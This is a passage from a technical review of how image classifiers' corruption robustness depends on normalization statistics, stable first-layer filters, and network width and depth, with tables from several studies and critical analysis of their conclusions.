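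In tests by Schneider and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified about 76% of clean images correctly and 39.2% of corrupted ones, a loss of about 37 points. Re-estimating the means and variances on corrupted images restored 11.5 of those points, less than a third. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as noise that rescaling leaves in place or detail that blur has erased. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that changes in means and variances mostly explain the loss of accuracy.

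Networks without batch normalization are also vulnerable to corruption. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image separately, and another with Fixup, which chooses the initial weights so that normalization is unnecessary. These networks had mCEs of 72.4% and 72.0%, slightly better than the standard network's 76.7% but much worse than the 62.2% it reached with fresh statistics. The team suspects that corruption shifts the channels of these networks too, and that the shift is harder to correct because no single step exposes it.

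More varied training images can reduce the mismatch. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, new statistics lowered the mCE from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same architecture was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE was 51.7%, and new statistics changed it by only 0.1 points. For a larger version, new statistics raised the mCE slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%.

### How the damage grows from layer to layer

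Means and variances summarise a channel over many images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, instead followed what happens to a channel when a single image changes. They call all the computation that leads from the image to one channel a pathway. If *z* is the channel's output for a clean image *x*, and ẑ is its output for the corrupted image *h(x)*, the distortion is

$$D(z,\hat{z}) = \frac{\lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}.$$

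*D* is the size of the change in the channel divided by the size of the change in the image, both after normalization. A feature is robust if *D* is below a chosen threshold, and a pathway is robust if its average *D* over many images is below that threshold. For example, if the image changes by 0.5 and the channel by 0.1, *D* is 0.2, so the feature is robust at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.1.

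In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell steadily from the first layer to the deepest layers under Gaussian noise and fog. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern for the other 13 corruption types. They suggest that deeper channels are more sensitive because each covers a larger part of the image and responds to its overall structure.

A channel can be perfectly robust by this definition and still be useless. If it outputs zero for every image, its distortion is zero, but it contributes nothing to the label. The channel in the low-contrast example changes a great deal, yet a simple rescaling restores it. So the decline in robustness with depth means that signals move further from their clean values, but it does not necessarily mean that the network has lost the information in them.

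To test whether stable channels matter for the label, Yang and colleagues split the channels in the first layer of the ResNet-18 into halves by average distortion. They kept one half, set the other to zero, and trained a new final layer on clean images. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller for all 15 corruption types when they kept the stable half.

Removing half of the first-layer channels shows directly that they are not interchangeable, because the result depends on which half remains. But a narrow gap between clean and corrupted accuracy may only reflect low accuracy on clean images, a bias that relative mCE shares.

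### Selecting and copying stable filters

Yang and colleagues turned this finding into a training method. During the first few epochs (passes through the training set), they compare the first layer's outputs for clean images with its outputs for versions with altered contrast and added noise. They keep the half of the filters whose outputs change least. They replace the other half with copies of those filters, with the input channels reordered and the weights flipped or transposed. In the main experiments, this first layer then stays fixed while the rest of the network learns.

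For a standard ResNet-50, the method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. For a WideResNet-50, mCE fell from 71.7% to 68.5% and clean accuracy fell by two points. For ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network with a stronger training procedure, mCE fell from 53.6% to 50.7%. But EfficientFormer-L1, a small transformer-based network, became slightly worse on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

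Adding the altered copies comes close to testing whether deliberate redundancy helps. In a ResNet-18, selecting stable filters without copying them raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the copies raised it to 34.8%. Copies with random noise added to their weights worked about as well as flipped ones. Eight training runs of the full method ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight beat the ordinary network, but the 1.3-point gain that seems to come from copying is smaller than the spread between runs. The copies also replaced the less stable filters, so removing those filters could explain the gain.

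The choice of altered images also matters. The method selects filters partly for their stability under contrast changes and noise, which are both in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues also tried solarization, which inverts bright pixels and is not one of the 15 test types. Accuracy was then 33.8%, lower than in any of the eight runs with contrast and noise. Some of the benefit therefore seems to depend on how closely the altered images resemble the test corruptions, although one run is not enough to show how much.

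Results for individual corruptions suggest what the stable filters have in common. The table gives the corruption error, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 trained with a stronger procedure.

| | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | Snow | Fog | Brightness | Mean of 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer | 67.5 | 80.7 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 66.5 |
| Stable filters and copies | 57.0 | 54.7 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 50.2 | 61.5 |

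Accuracy improved under noise and fell in fog, which matches the frequency trade-off that Yin and colleagues described. A filter that ignores fine detail hardly changes when noise is added to the image, so selecting for stability may largely mean selecting filters that respond to low frequencies. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in fog improved in ConvNeXt-base and in MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices.

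The method worked best in the first layer. When Yang and colleagues applied it at the deepest of the five positions they tried in a ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images fell to 30.6%, lower than the ordinary network's. They conclude that it is best to act before unstable signals spread. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 69.2% to 66.5%, so interfering with deep layers may simply harm the network's ability to recognise objects.

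Without recomputed batch normalization statistics, the stable first layer raised the score by 3.5 points over all severities. When the network recomputed its statistics from the corrupted images, the stable layer raised the score at the highest severity by only 0.4 points, from 31.5% to 31.9%. Although the two comparisons use different severities, the smaller gain suggests that stable filters work partly by keeping the means and variances of later channels close to their stored values.

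### Stability that fades during training

If the first layers matter so much, one would like to know whether training makes them stable or unstable. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, tracked a ResNet-18 through training and compared its features for clean and corrupted images at each stage. They used two measures:

- Centred kernel alignment compares the relations between images. If two photographs produce similar features when clean, they should still do so when corrupted. The score is 1 when the whole pattern of similarities is unchanged.
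- Mutual information measures how much the features of a corrupted image reveal about those of its clean original. The researchers estimated it with InfoNCE, which rests on how well one can pick out the matching original from a set of candidates.

Both scores declined in the first layers during training, and the alignment fell further at higher severities. In the deep layers, the scores fluctuated or stayed level. So the first layers became better suited to clean photographs while their outputs became less consistent under corruption.

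The researchers then took the first layers from early, middle and late points in training, held them fixed and retrained the rest of the network. When the first layers came from early in training, the classification loss changed more gently as the input was perturbed. This is better evidence than the two scores alone because the networks differed only in when their first layers were taken. But a gentler change in the loss does not necessarily mean higher accuracy on fog or blur.

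Two changes to training are meant to improve accuracy directly. One stops updating the first layers after a few epochs. The other trains them for longer, then restores their weights from an earlier epoch and continues with a much lower learning rate, which makes each later update smaller. The table compares both with the other changes to a standard ResNet-50, by average accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Change to the network | Uses corrupted test images | Accuracy (%) |
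|---|---|---|
| None | No | 39.2 |
| First layers stop learning early | No | 42.5 |
| Stable first-layer filters and copies | No | 42.7 |
| First layers return to earlier weights | No | 43.1 |
| New statistics from 32 images | Yes | 48.7 |
| New statistics from 50,000 images | Yes | 50.7 |

The researchers' own timing experiment poses a problem for the idea that robustness emerges early in training. They stopped training the first layers of a ResNet-18 at various points between epoch 0 and epoch 40, then tested the networks on corrupted versions of ImageNet-100. All of these networks were more accurate than one trained the ordinary way, even the one stopped at epoch 0, whose first-layer filters kept their random starting values. Accuracy declined slightly the later they stopped.

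Training did not create robustness that was present before it began. A simpler reading is that random filters pass on the content of an image in a fairly stable form, and that training on clean photographs gradually replaces this stability with sensitivity to detail that helps on clean images. The frequency results fit this reading, since networks with protected first layers made fewer errors when the researchers added medium- and high-frequency waves. The reading also fits the earlier finding that networks can perform well with random spatial filters if they have enough channels.

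It is less clear that the first layers limit robustness, as Yang and colleagues believe. They compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with ones trained using AugMix, Mixup (which blends pairs of training images) or a newer training procedure. At each depth, they trained a simple classifier on the features and measured how much accuracy it lost under corruption. All three methods greatly reduced this loss in deep layers but left it almost unchanged in the first ones. The researchers think the first layers could be made more robust. But the result also shows that a network can become much more robust without more stable first layers, if its later layers make better use of their input.

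A network with many channels can also lose a good deal of robustness in ordinary training. Among the networks tested on ImageNet-100, WideResNet-50 gained most from protecting its first layers. Its mCE fell from 88.3% to 72.6% when those layers stopped learning early and to 71.8% when they returned to earlier weights, while MobileNetV2's fell from 95.8% to about 93%. The networks differ in much more than width, so this comparison can't show that wide networks lose more robustness than narrow ones.

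### The entropy explanation

*Feature Collapse Under Corruption* (2026) offers a different explanation. According to its abstract, corruptions often push a network's features into a high-entropy state, and predictions then depend on a small number of fragile features. The claim covers convolutional networks, transformers and large pretrained models such as DinoV3.

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread over a set of possibilities:

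$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If the *p* values are each channel's share of total activity, high entropy means that activity is spread widely. With four channels, the entropy is about 1.36 bits when one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, and it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each has 25%. A network with high entropy could still rely on few features, because its last layer might give large weights to only a few channels. The *p* values could also be class probabilities, in which case high entropy would mean that the network's prediction is uncertain.

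The abstract doesn't specify which type of entropy it refers to, and the lay summary mentions only uncertainty in the data and the features. The abstract also doesn't describe an experiment that tests whether higher entropy causes errors. Corruption could raise entropy and cause errors independently. A causal test would change the entropy of the features without changing the damage to the image, then check whether accuracy changed.

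The proposed remedy, Dem-HEC, creates slightly altered images that produce high entropy and fine-tunes the network on them together with clean ones. An earlier copy of the network serves as a teacher to keep predictions stable. The abstract reports better robustness than competing methods, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. These results do not test the entropy explanation, because training on difficult altered images often improves robustness whatever the reason for choosing them, as it did with AutoAugment and repainted photographs. The entropy explanation is therefore a hypothesis about corrupted features, and the abstract gives no reason to prefer it to an explanation based on mismatched means and variances.

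### What the last layer does with damaged channels

The last layer determines the label by computing a score for each class as a weighted sum of its channels, so some channels raise the score and others lower it. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) examined how these contributions add up in a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of pets.

Shu changed the texture of the background and measured how much this altered the network's output. The pet itself stayed the same, so ideally the output would hardly move. He divided the change into a contribution *t*₁ from channels with positive weights and *t*₂ from channels with negative weights, and compared the total with the parts:

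$$R = \frac{(t_1+t_2)^2}{t_1^2+t_2^2}.$$

*R* is 2 when the contributions are equal and 0 when they cancel completely. Contributions of 1 and −0.05 give about 0.90, and contributions of 1 and −0.2 give about 0.62.

Blurring the images reduced the network's accuracy from 87.6% to 25.9%. The background also affected the output more, with the energy of the two channel groups' combined response to it rising from 0.00351 to 0.00559. This energy rose even though the groups cancelled a larger share of each other's response (*R* fell from 0.906 to 0.619), because their separate contributions grew by more than the extra cancellation removed.

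This measurement covers only one network and one kind of corruption, and it doesn't show that the background caused the errors. Blur also weakens the evidence from the pet itself, which may matter more than the background.

Shu's other measurements are more directly relevant to redundancy. He divided the channels of image classifiers into four fixed, non-overlapping blocks and again changed the background texture. The responses in different blocks matched more closely when they came from the same image than from different images. Each block therefore carried a recognisable trace of the same change, which is a form of channel redundancy. But the blocks shared information about the background, and extra copies of that can't help a network recognise a blurred object.

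## Networks of different width and depth compared on corrupted images

If extra channels protect a network, wide networks should lose less accuracy than narrow ones on the same corrupted images. Researchers have tested networks of many sizes this way, but larger networks usually differ from smaller ones in more than width. They may also have more layers, a different arrangement of layers or better training, and they nearly always classify clean images more accurately.

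### From AlexNet to ResNeXt on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested existing networks on ImageNet-C, so the networks in the table below differ in architecture, depth, width and number of weights. The figures are percentages, and lower is better. The number in a network's name is how many layers it has.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
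| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50's mCE is 23 points lower than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE is 5 points higher. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to 21.1% on corrupted ones, averaged over the 15 corruption types. Benz and colleagues measured 32.9% on corrupted images for ResNet-18 and 39.2% for ResNet-50, whose clean accuracies are 69.8% and 76.1%. Corruption therefore lowers accuracy by about 35 points for AlexNet and 37 for each ResNet, so ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images only because its clean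 accuracy is almost 20 points higher.

Counting the percentage points of accuracy lost puts accurate models at a disadvantage, so it helps to also compare the odds of a correct answer, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The logit used for effective robustness is the logarithm of these odds. Corruption cuts AlexNet's odds from 1.30 to 0.27, a factor of 4.9. It cuts ResNet-18's odds by a factor of 4.7 and ResNet-50's by 4.9. The effect on the three networks is also about equal on this scale, which supports Hendrycks and Dietterich's view that robustness itself had barely changed. However, ResNet-50 looks better when measured by the share of accuracy it keeps, about 52% compared with AlexNet's 37%.

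Losses vary widely around the average, depending on the corruption. AlexNet loses 13 points when brightness changes, and ResNet-50 loses 8. With JPEG compression, AlexNet loses 17 points and ResNet-50 about 23. With elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image, AlexNet loses 21 points and ResNet-50 loses 31. ResNet-50 also loses slightly more points than AlexNet under the three kinds of noise.

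VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are within a point of each other in accuracy on clean images, but their mCEs are 9 points apart. Batch normalization may account for part of the gap, since the ResNets use it and the plain VGG networks don't. Adding it to VGG-19 lowered relative mCE by almost 12 points without any change in width or depth.

#### DenseNet and ResNeXt

DenseNet and ResNeXt finally brought relative mCE well below AlexNet's level. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A ResNeXt layer processes several groups of channels in parallel and combines the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich call both designs feature aggregation.

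DenseNet-121 has a clean error rate 1.7 points higher than ResNet-50's but an mCE 3.3 points lower, so clean accuracy can't explain its lower mCE. ResNeXt-50 improves on ResNet-50 by only one point on clean images but by 8.5 points of mCE. These comparisons between architectures suggest that how a network combines its channels matters at least as much as how many it has.

MSDNet and Multigrid networks process an image at several resolutions in parallel. They also have lower mCEs than ResNet-50, at 73.6% and 73.3%, although their clean error is slightly higher, at 24.6% for both. The Multigrid network did especially well on noise.

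Hendrycks and Dietterich based their remark about redundancy on the larger DenseNet and ResNeXt models. DenseNet-161 has a relative mCE 8 points lower than DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 improves on ResNeXt-50 by about as much. These gains are convincing because relative mCE tends to penalise accurate models. They expected even more depth, width and feature aggregation to bring further improvement. But DenseNet-161 has more layers and more channels per layer than DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 has twice as many layers as ResNeXt-50, so the gains could come from depth alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich also didn't look inside the networks for repeated information.

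A network's flip rate is how often its answer changes when an image changes slightly from one frame to the next, expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. It was 58.0% for ResNet-50, 52.4% for ResNeXt-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101. Larger networks seem to change their answers less often, but a lower flip rate doesn't always come with better accuracy on corrupted images. VGG-19 has a lower flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mean corruption error (mCE).

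#### Why a better corrupted score is not enough

A wide network may also score better on corrupted images simply because it is a better classifier. Among Yang and colleagues' baselines, WideResNet-50 had an mCE 5 points lower than ResNet-50. The two have the same depth, but WideResNet-50 has more channels inside each block. It is also more accurate on clean photographs, so some of those 5 points would appear even if corruption reduced both networks' accuracy by the same amount. To separate the effect of width from that of the extra weights, one would have to widen a network while removing enough weights to keep the total constant.

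### Width and depth varied one at a time

Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied width and depth separately in WideResNets, whose names give the number of layers and then the widening factor (28 and 10 in WideResNet-28-10). They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and added noise only at test time.

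The table gives percentage accuracy under three strengths of Gaussian noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a variance of 0.005 shifts a typical pixel by about 7% of the brightness range.

| Layers | Widening factor | Clean | Variance 0.001 | Variance 0.005 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 40.7 | 22.4 |
| 28 | 4 | 95.7 | 84.9 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| 28 | 8 | 96.1 | 85.4 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
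| 28 | 10 | 96.1 | 85.5 | 48.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 10 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 40.6 | 22.5 |
| 22 | 10 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 46.6 | 27.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 53.0 | 33.8 |

Increasing the width factor from 1 to 4 raises accuracy at the middle noise level by 7 points, while going from 4 to 10 adds less than one. The increase from 1 to 4 also improves accuracy on clean images, but that accuracy starts at 93%, so the gain in percentage points understates the improvement. The odds of a correct answer rise by 60% on clean images and by 34% on noisy ones. The wider network is therefore better at classifying noisy images, but there is little sign that it is better protected against noise.

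Depth has a different effect. The networks with a widening factor of 10 all have almost the same clean accuracy, between 95.9% and 96.1%, but their accuracy at the middle noise level rises from 40.6% with 16 layers to 53.0% with 40. The differences in clean accuracy are too small to explain this 12-point gain.

The most informative comparison is between WideResNet-16-10 and WideResNet-28-1. The first has twelve fewer layers but ten times as many channels, and it is 2.6 points more accurate on clean images. At the two higher noise levels, the two networks are practically equal. The extra width made up for the missing layers, but the wider network lost more accuracy between clean and noisy images.

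In the networks that Strisciuglio and colleagues compared, the number of weights grows with both width and depth. Raising the widening factor from 1 to 10 increases it from 0.36 million to 36.4 million. But going from a factor of 4 to 10 multiplies the number of weights by six and helps much less than adding layers does, so the number of weights alone is not a good explanation for the effect of depth.

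The advantage of depth depends on the type of noise. When the team doubled the contrast of the images and added Poisson (shot) noise, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 62.3% between 16 and 22 layers and then stayed level. In the same test, widening the 28-layer network from a factor of 1 to 4 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 60.1%, but widening it further to a factor of 10 raised accuracy only to 62.6%.

#### What a different first layer changes

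The purpose of the experiments was to test a new first layer, inspired by neurons in the brain's visual system. Each of its filters *k* works together with an enlarged copy whose weights have the opposite sign:

$$P(I) = \Theta(k * I) - \alpha\,\Theta(-k_{\uparrow h} * I).$$

Here *I* is the image, ∗ is convolution, Θ replaces negative values with zero, ↑*h* enlarges the filter by a factor *h*, and α sets how much of the copy's response to subtract. A clean edge that matches the filter produces a strong response from *k* and little from its opposite. Noise tends to produce a response from both, so the subtraction removes some of the noise's effect. The copy takes its weights from the original filter, so the layer adds no parameters to learn.

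At a noise variance of 0.005, WideResNet-28-1 with this layer classified 50.3% of images correctly, slightly more than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has a hundred times as many weights. Under weaker noise, at a variance of 0.001, the wide network was more accurate, with 85.5% correct against 83.9%.

The new layer also changed the effect of width. Accuracy at a noise variance of 0.005 now rose with every increase in width, from 50.3% at a factor of 1 to 55.9% at 4, 60.1% at 8 and 63.2% at 10. Between factors of 4 and 10, clean accuracy differs by only 0.2 points, while accuracy under noise improves by more than 7. This is much better evidence that width protects against noise than the results from ordinary networks. Perhaps extra channels in later layers help under noise only when the first layer gives them a cleaner signal. The effect of depth levelled off, with accuracy of 63.2% at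 28 layers and 63.4% at 40.

Strisciuglio and colleagues report one result per network. Among the ordinary networks, a factor of 8 did slightly worse than a factor of 4 at one noise level, so differences of half a point probably mean nothing. The larger differences are less likely to be due to chance, but only repeated training runs would show how much they vary.

#### Four small networks for handwritten digits

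The team also varied the width of LeNet-5, an early network with two convolutional layers, by changing the number of channels in each layer. They tested it on images of handwritten digits. The table shows per cent accuracy for the versions without the new layer. The last column is for one setting in which they altered the contrast and added Poisson noise.

| Channels in first layer | Channels in second layer | Clean | Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | Altered contrast and Poisson noise |
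|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 98.6 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| 6 | 8 | 98.9 | 73.9 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 99.1 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| 6 | 16 | 98.9 | 86.5 | 80.4 |

Doubling the channels in the second layer raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 8 to 13 points and barely changed it on clean images. This suggests that width protects against noise, but the networks with more channels in that layer also have larger layers after the convolutions, so the extra channels may not be the only cause. Widening the first layer made no difference in one case and lowered accuracy by almost 5 points in the other.

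The last column breaks this pattern, with the widest and narrowest networks both falling to about 80% while the two in between stayed near 97%. So a wide network that performs best under one kind of noise can do much worse than narrower ones under another. Strisciuglio and colleagues suspect that the two weaker networks had become too specialised to their training images.

### Width under different training methods

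The training method can change how two networks compare. In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide-ResNet-28x2 five times with each of eight methods, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C. Their averages over the five runs are more reliable than single results.

Most of the methods combine images, as Mixup does. Manifold Mixup blends the features inside the network instead, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Puzzle Mix chooses the pasted parts to keep the important regions. Noisy Feature Mixup adds random noise to the blends. AugMix trains the network to make similar predictions for differently altered copies of the same image, and NoisyMix combines AugMix with Noisy Feature Mixup. The table shows average per cent accuracy on corrupted images.

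| Training method | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10-C, Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100-C, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 74.9 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Mixup | 80.4 | 80.8 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.7 | 77.7 | 53.4 | 53.2 |
| CutMix | 73.0 | 71.6 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| Puzzle Mix | 84.1 | 82.6 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 83.3 | 82.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
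| AugMix | 88.8 | 90.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| NoisyMix | 91.2 | 91.8 | 71.0 | 71.9 |

The Wide-ResNet was more accurate on clean images in all 16 comparisons. On corrupted images it was more accurate in seven, less accurate in eight and equal in one. Its accuracy fell less than the other network's between clean and corrupted images in only two cases, ordinary training and AugMix on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of these two networks handles corruption better.

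Some of the differences are too consistent to be chance. On CIFAR-10-C, every Wide-ResNet run beat every ResNet-18 run with AugMix, but every ResNet-18 run beat every Wide-ResNet run with Puzzle Mix. Erichson and colleagues conclude that wide architectures help with AugMix and NoisyMix but hurt with Puzzle Mix and Noisy Feature Mixup.

However, the networks' names make this conclusion misleading. The "x2" in Wide-ResNet-28x2 means that it is twice as wide as a very thin basic network. In the usual designs, its main stages have 32, 64 and 128 channels, while those of ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512. If Erichson and colleagues used these designs, their "wide" network was the narrower one, with about 1.5 million weights compared with 11 million for ResNet-18. It was also ten layers deeper. Because the networks differ in depth as well as width, the experiment can't show whether width helps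 or hurts.

Changing the network architecture changed accuracy on corrupted images by at most 2.1 points, far less than the 18 to 25 points from changing the training method with the network held fixed.

### Does robustness grow with model size?

Wang and colleagues evaluated many published networks with the same program, which avoids small differences in how research groups prepare the images. They write in their survey that larger models are not necessarily more robust to corruptions, and that the improvement in large models is negligible given the computing power they need.

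Wang and colleagues' measurements support a milder conclusion. The table compares smaller and larger models from several families, listing the smaller model's result first. Many of the models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, or hybrids that combine this method with convolutions. Wang and colleagues did not vary width or depth themselves, and the larger models in a family are often both wider and deeper. Swin, ConvNeXt and BEiTv2 had extra training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs.

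| Family and versions | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, B2 and B4 | 9.1, 19.3 | 77.8, 79.3 | 66.8, 58.9 | 86.4, 74.4 |
| CoAtNet, nano and 0 | 15.1, 27.4 | 77.4, 78.9 | 60.3, 61.0 | 72.3, 78.8 |
| MaxViT, S and L | 68.9, 211.8 | 84.4, 84.9 | 49.1, 46.0 | 67.6, 61.8 |
| MViTv2, B and L | 51.5, 218.0 | 84.2, 85.1 | 44.5, 41.9 | 56.8, 53.5 |
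| VOLO, D3 and D5 | 86.3, 295.5 | 85.2, 86.1 | 46.9, 42.9 | 63.2, 57.3 |
| Swin, S and L | 49.6, 196.5 | 83.1, 85.8 | 50.5, 41.7 | 66.7, 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt, B and L | 88.6, 197.8 | 85.5, 86.3 | 47.1, 47.1 | 67.5, 69.6 |
| BEiTv2, B and L | 86.5, 304.4 | 86.1, 87.4 | 37.5, 28.6 | 44.8, 29.7 |

Six of the eight larger networks have both a lower mCE and a lower relative mCE than their smaller versions. For example, the larger MaxViT is only half a point more accurate on clean images, but its relative mCE is almost 6 points lower. The two exceptions are CoAtNet-0 and the larger ConvNeXt. CoAtNet-0 has nearly twice as many weights as the nano version but is worse by both measures. The larger ConvNeXt classifies clean images better but does no better on corrupted ones.

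Larger networks in the MViTv2 family are more robust, but quadrupling the number of weights lowered mCE by less than 3 points. "Negligible" describes this gain relative to the extra computation, for which a user may reasonably want a larger improvement.

The number of weights is a poor predictor of mCE across network families. EdgeNeXt-B has 18.5 million weights and an mCE of 53.2%, while the largest network in the survey's BiT family, a set of ResNets trained on extra data, has 936.5 million weights and an mCE of 58.9%.

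Training also mattered more than size within BiT. The 50-layer version, with 25.6 million weights, had an mCE of 70.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version of the same size trained by distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the output of a stronger one, had an mCE of 52.8%. That was lower than the mCE of the network with almost 37 times as many weights. The distilled version was also 9 points more accurate on clean images than the fine-tuned one, so part of its advantage is general accuracy. Its relative mCE was also lower, at 71.2% against 80.4%.

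### Which design choices predict robustness to noise

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 published networks on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. They ranked the networks by accuracy on clean images and then by accuracy under noise, and counted how many places each one moved. They also compared pairs of vision transformers that differed in one setting, and found that patch size and image resolution affected the change in rank considerably more than model size did.

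Comparing the models by accuracy gives a different result from comparing them by rank. The table covers transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Patch size is the side length of a patch in pixels, and resolution is the side length of the whole image.

| Version | Patch size | Resolution | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Points lost | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
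| Tiny | 16 | 224 | 75.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 | 111 |
| Small | 16 | 224 | 81.4 | 62.4 | 19.0 | 165 |
| Base | 16 | 224 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 65 |
| Large | 16 | 224 | 85.8 | 76.6 | 9.2 | 86 |
| Base | 8 | 224 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 27 |
| Base | 32 | 224 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | 327 |
| Base | 16 | 384 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 15.1 | −79 |

The base version with 32-pixel patches rises 327 places, yet it is less accurate under noise than the one with 16-pixel patches and loses more points. It rises because many networks with similar clean accuracy do even worse under noise. The change in rank is therefore a rough form of effective robustness and has the same weakness. A choice can lower accuracy on both clean and noisy images and still look like an improvement. A network already near the top also has few places left to gain.

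Model size has a large effect on accuracy. The tiny, small and base versions differ mainly in width, since they normally all have 12 layers but represent each patch with 192, 384 and 768 numbers respectively. The large version is deeper as well as wider. From tiny to base, width quadruples and the accuracy lost under noise shrinks from 35 points to 13. Noise divides the tiny version's odds of a correct answer by 4.5 and the base version's by only 2.2.

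This comparison favours width more clearly than any other between ordinary networks here. It is not fully controlled, because the training recipe for these transformers varies the amount of augmentation and regularization, and the three sizes may not have received the same amounts. It also covers only one kind of corruption. Better clean accuracy may explain part of the gain, since even the wide base version moved up fewer places than the tiny one.

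#### Changes that leave width and depth alone

Kim and colleagues recommend four choices for robustness to noise, none of which requires more layers or a wider network: large filters or patches at the start of the network, low image resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and ordinary supervised transformers instead of CLIP.

Large filters should help against noise because they can average over more pixels. If each pixel has independent noise of variance σ², a filter that averages a square of *k* × *k* pixels reduces the variance to σ²/*k*², so doubling *k* cuts it to a quarter. Smoothing an image and then reducing its resolution has a similar effect. The team trained ResNet-50 networks on five small collections of photographs, including pets, birds and cars, and found that larger first-layer filters and lower resolutions made them more accurate under noise.

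Pooling reduces a small window of values to one. Max pooling keeps the largest value, which noise has often pushed up, while average pooling lets positive and negative errors cancel. Replacing max pooling in the first part of ResNet-50 raised accuracy on noisy photographs of aircraft from 27.3% to 43.1%, but the gain for birds was less than a percentage point.

The explanation for CLIP concerns how images are prepared before they enter the network. A program subtracts one constant from each colour value and divides the result by another. CLIP divides by about 0.26 and many other transformers by 0.5, so noise of the same strength can be up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches a CLIP network. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model on pet photographs with the constants those other transformers use, its accuracy under noise rose from 76.3% to 87.2%. The difference in noise size doesn't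 fully explain this gain, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges the image as well as the noise.

The same team compared two ResNets of different depth but otherwise similar design, one with 50 layers and one with 101. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, averaged over repeated runs.

| Photographs | Clean, 50 layers | Clean, 101 layers | Noise, 50 layers | Noise, 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
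| Pets | 84.7 | 84.3 | 53.9 | 58.9 |
| Various objects | 80.6 | 80.9 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Aircraft | 70.7 | 70.0 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
| Birds | 66.1 | 66.1 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Cars | 83.9 | 81.6 | 58.9 | 56.0 |

The deeper network did better on pets and objects with almost no difference in clean accuracy, as in the WideResNet experiments. It did worse on cars, where its clean accuracy was also lower. The results for aircraft and birds show no clear difference, given standard deviations of roughly 1 to 3 points between runs. Depth seems to help against noise in some settings, but doubling it does not reliably help.

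### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on medical images

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They measured the probability that a network still gives the correct label after a random change of limited size to the image. Like accuracy under corruption, this probability measures average rather than worst-case performance.

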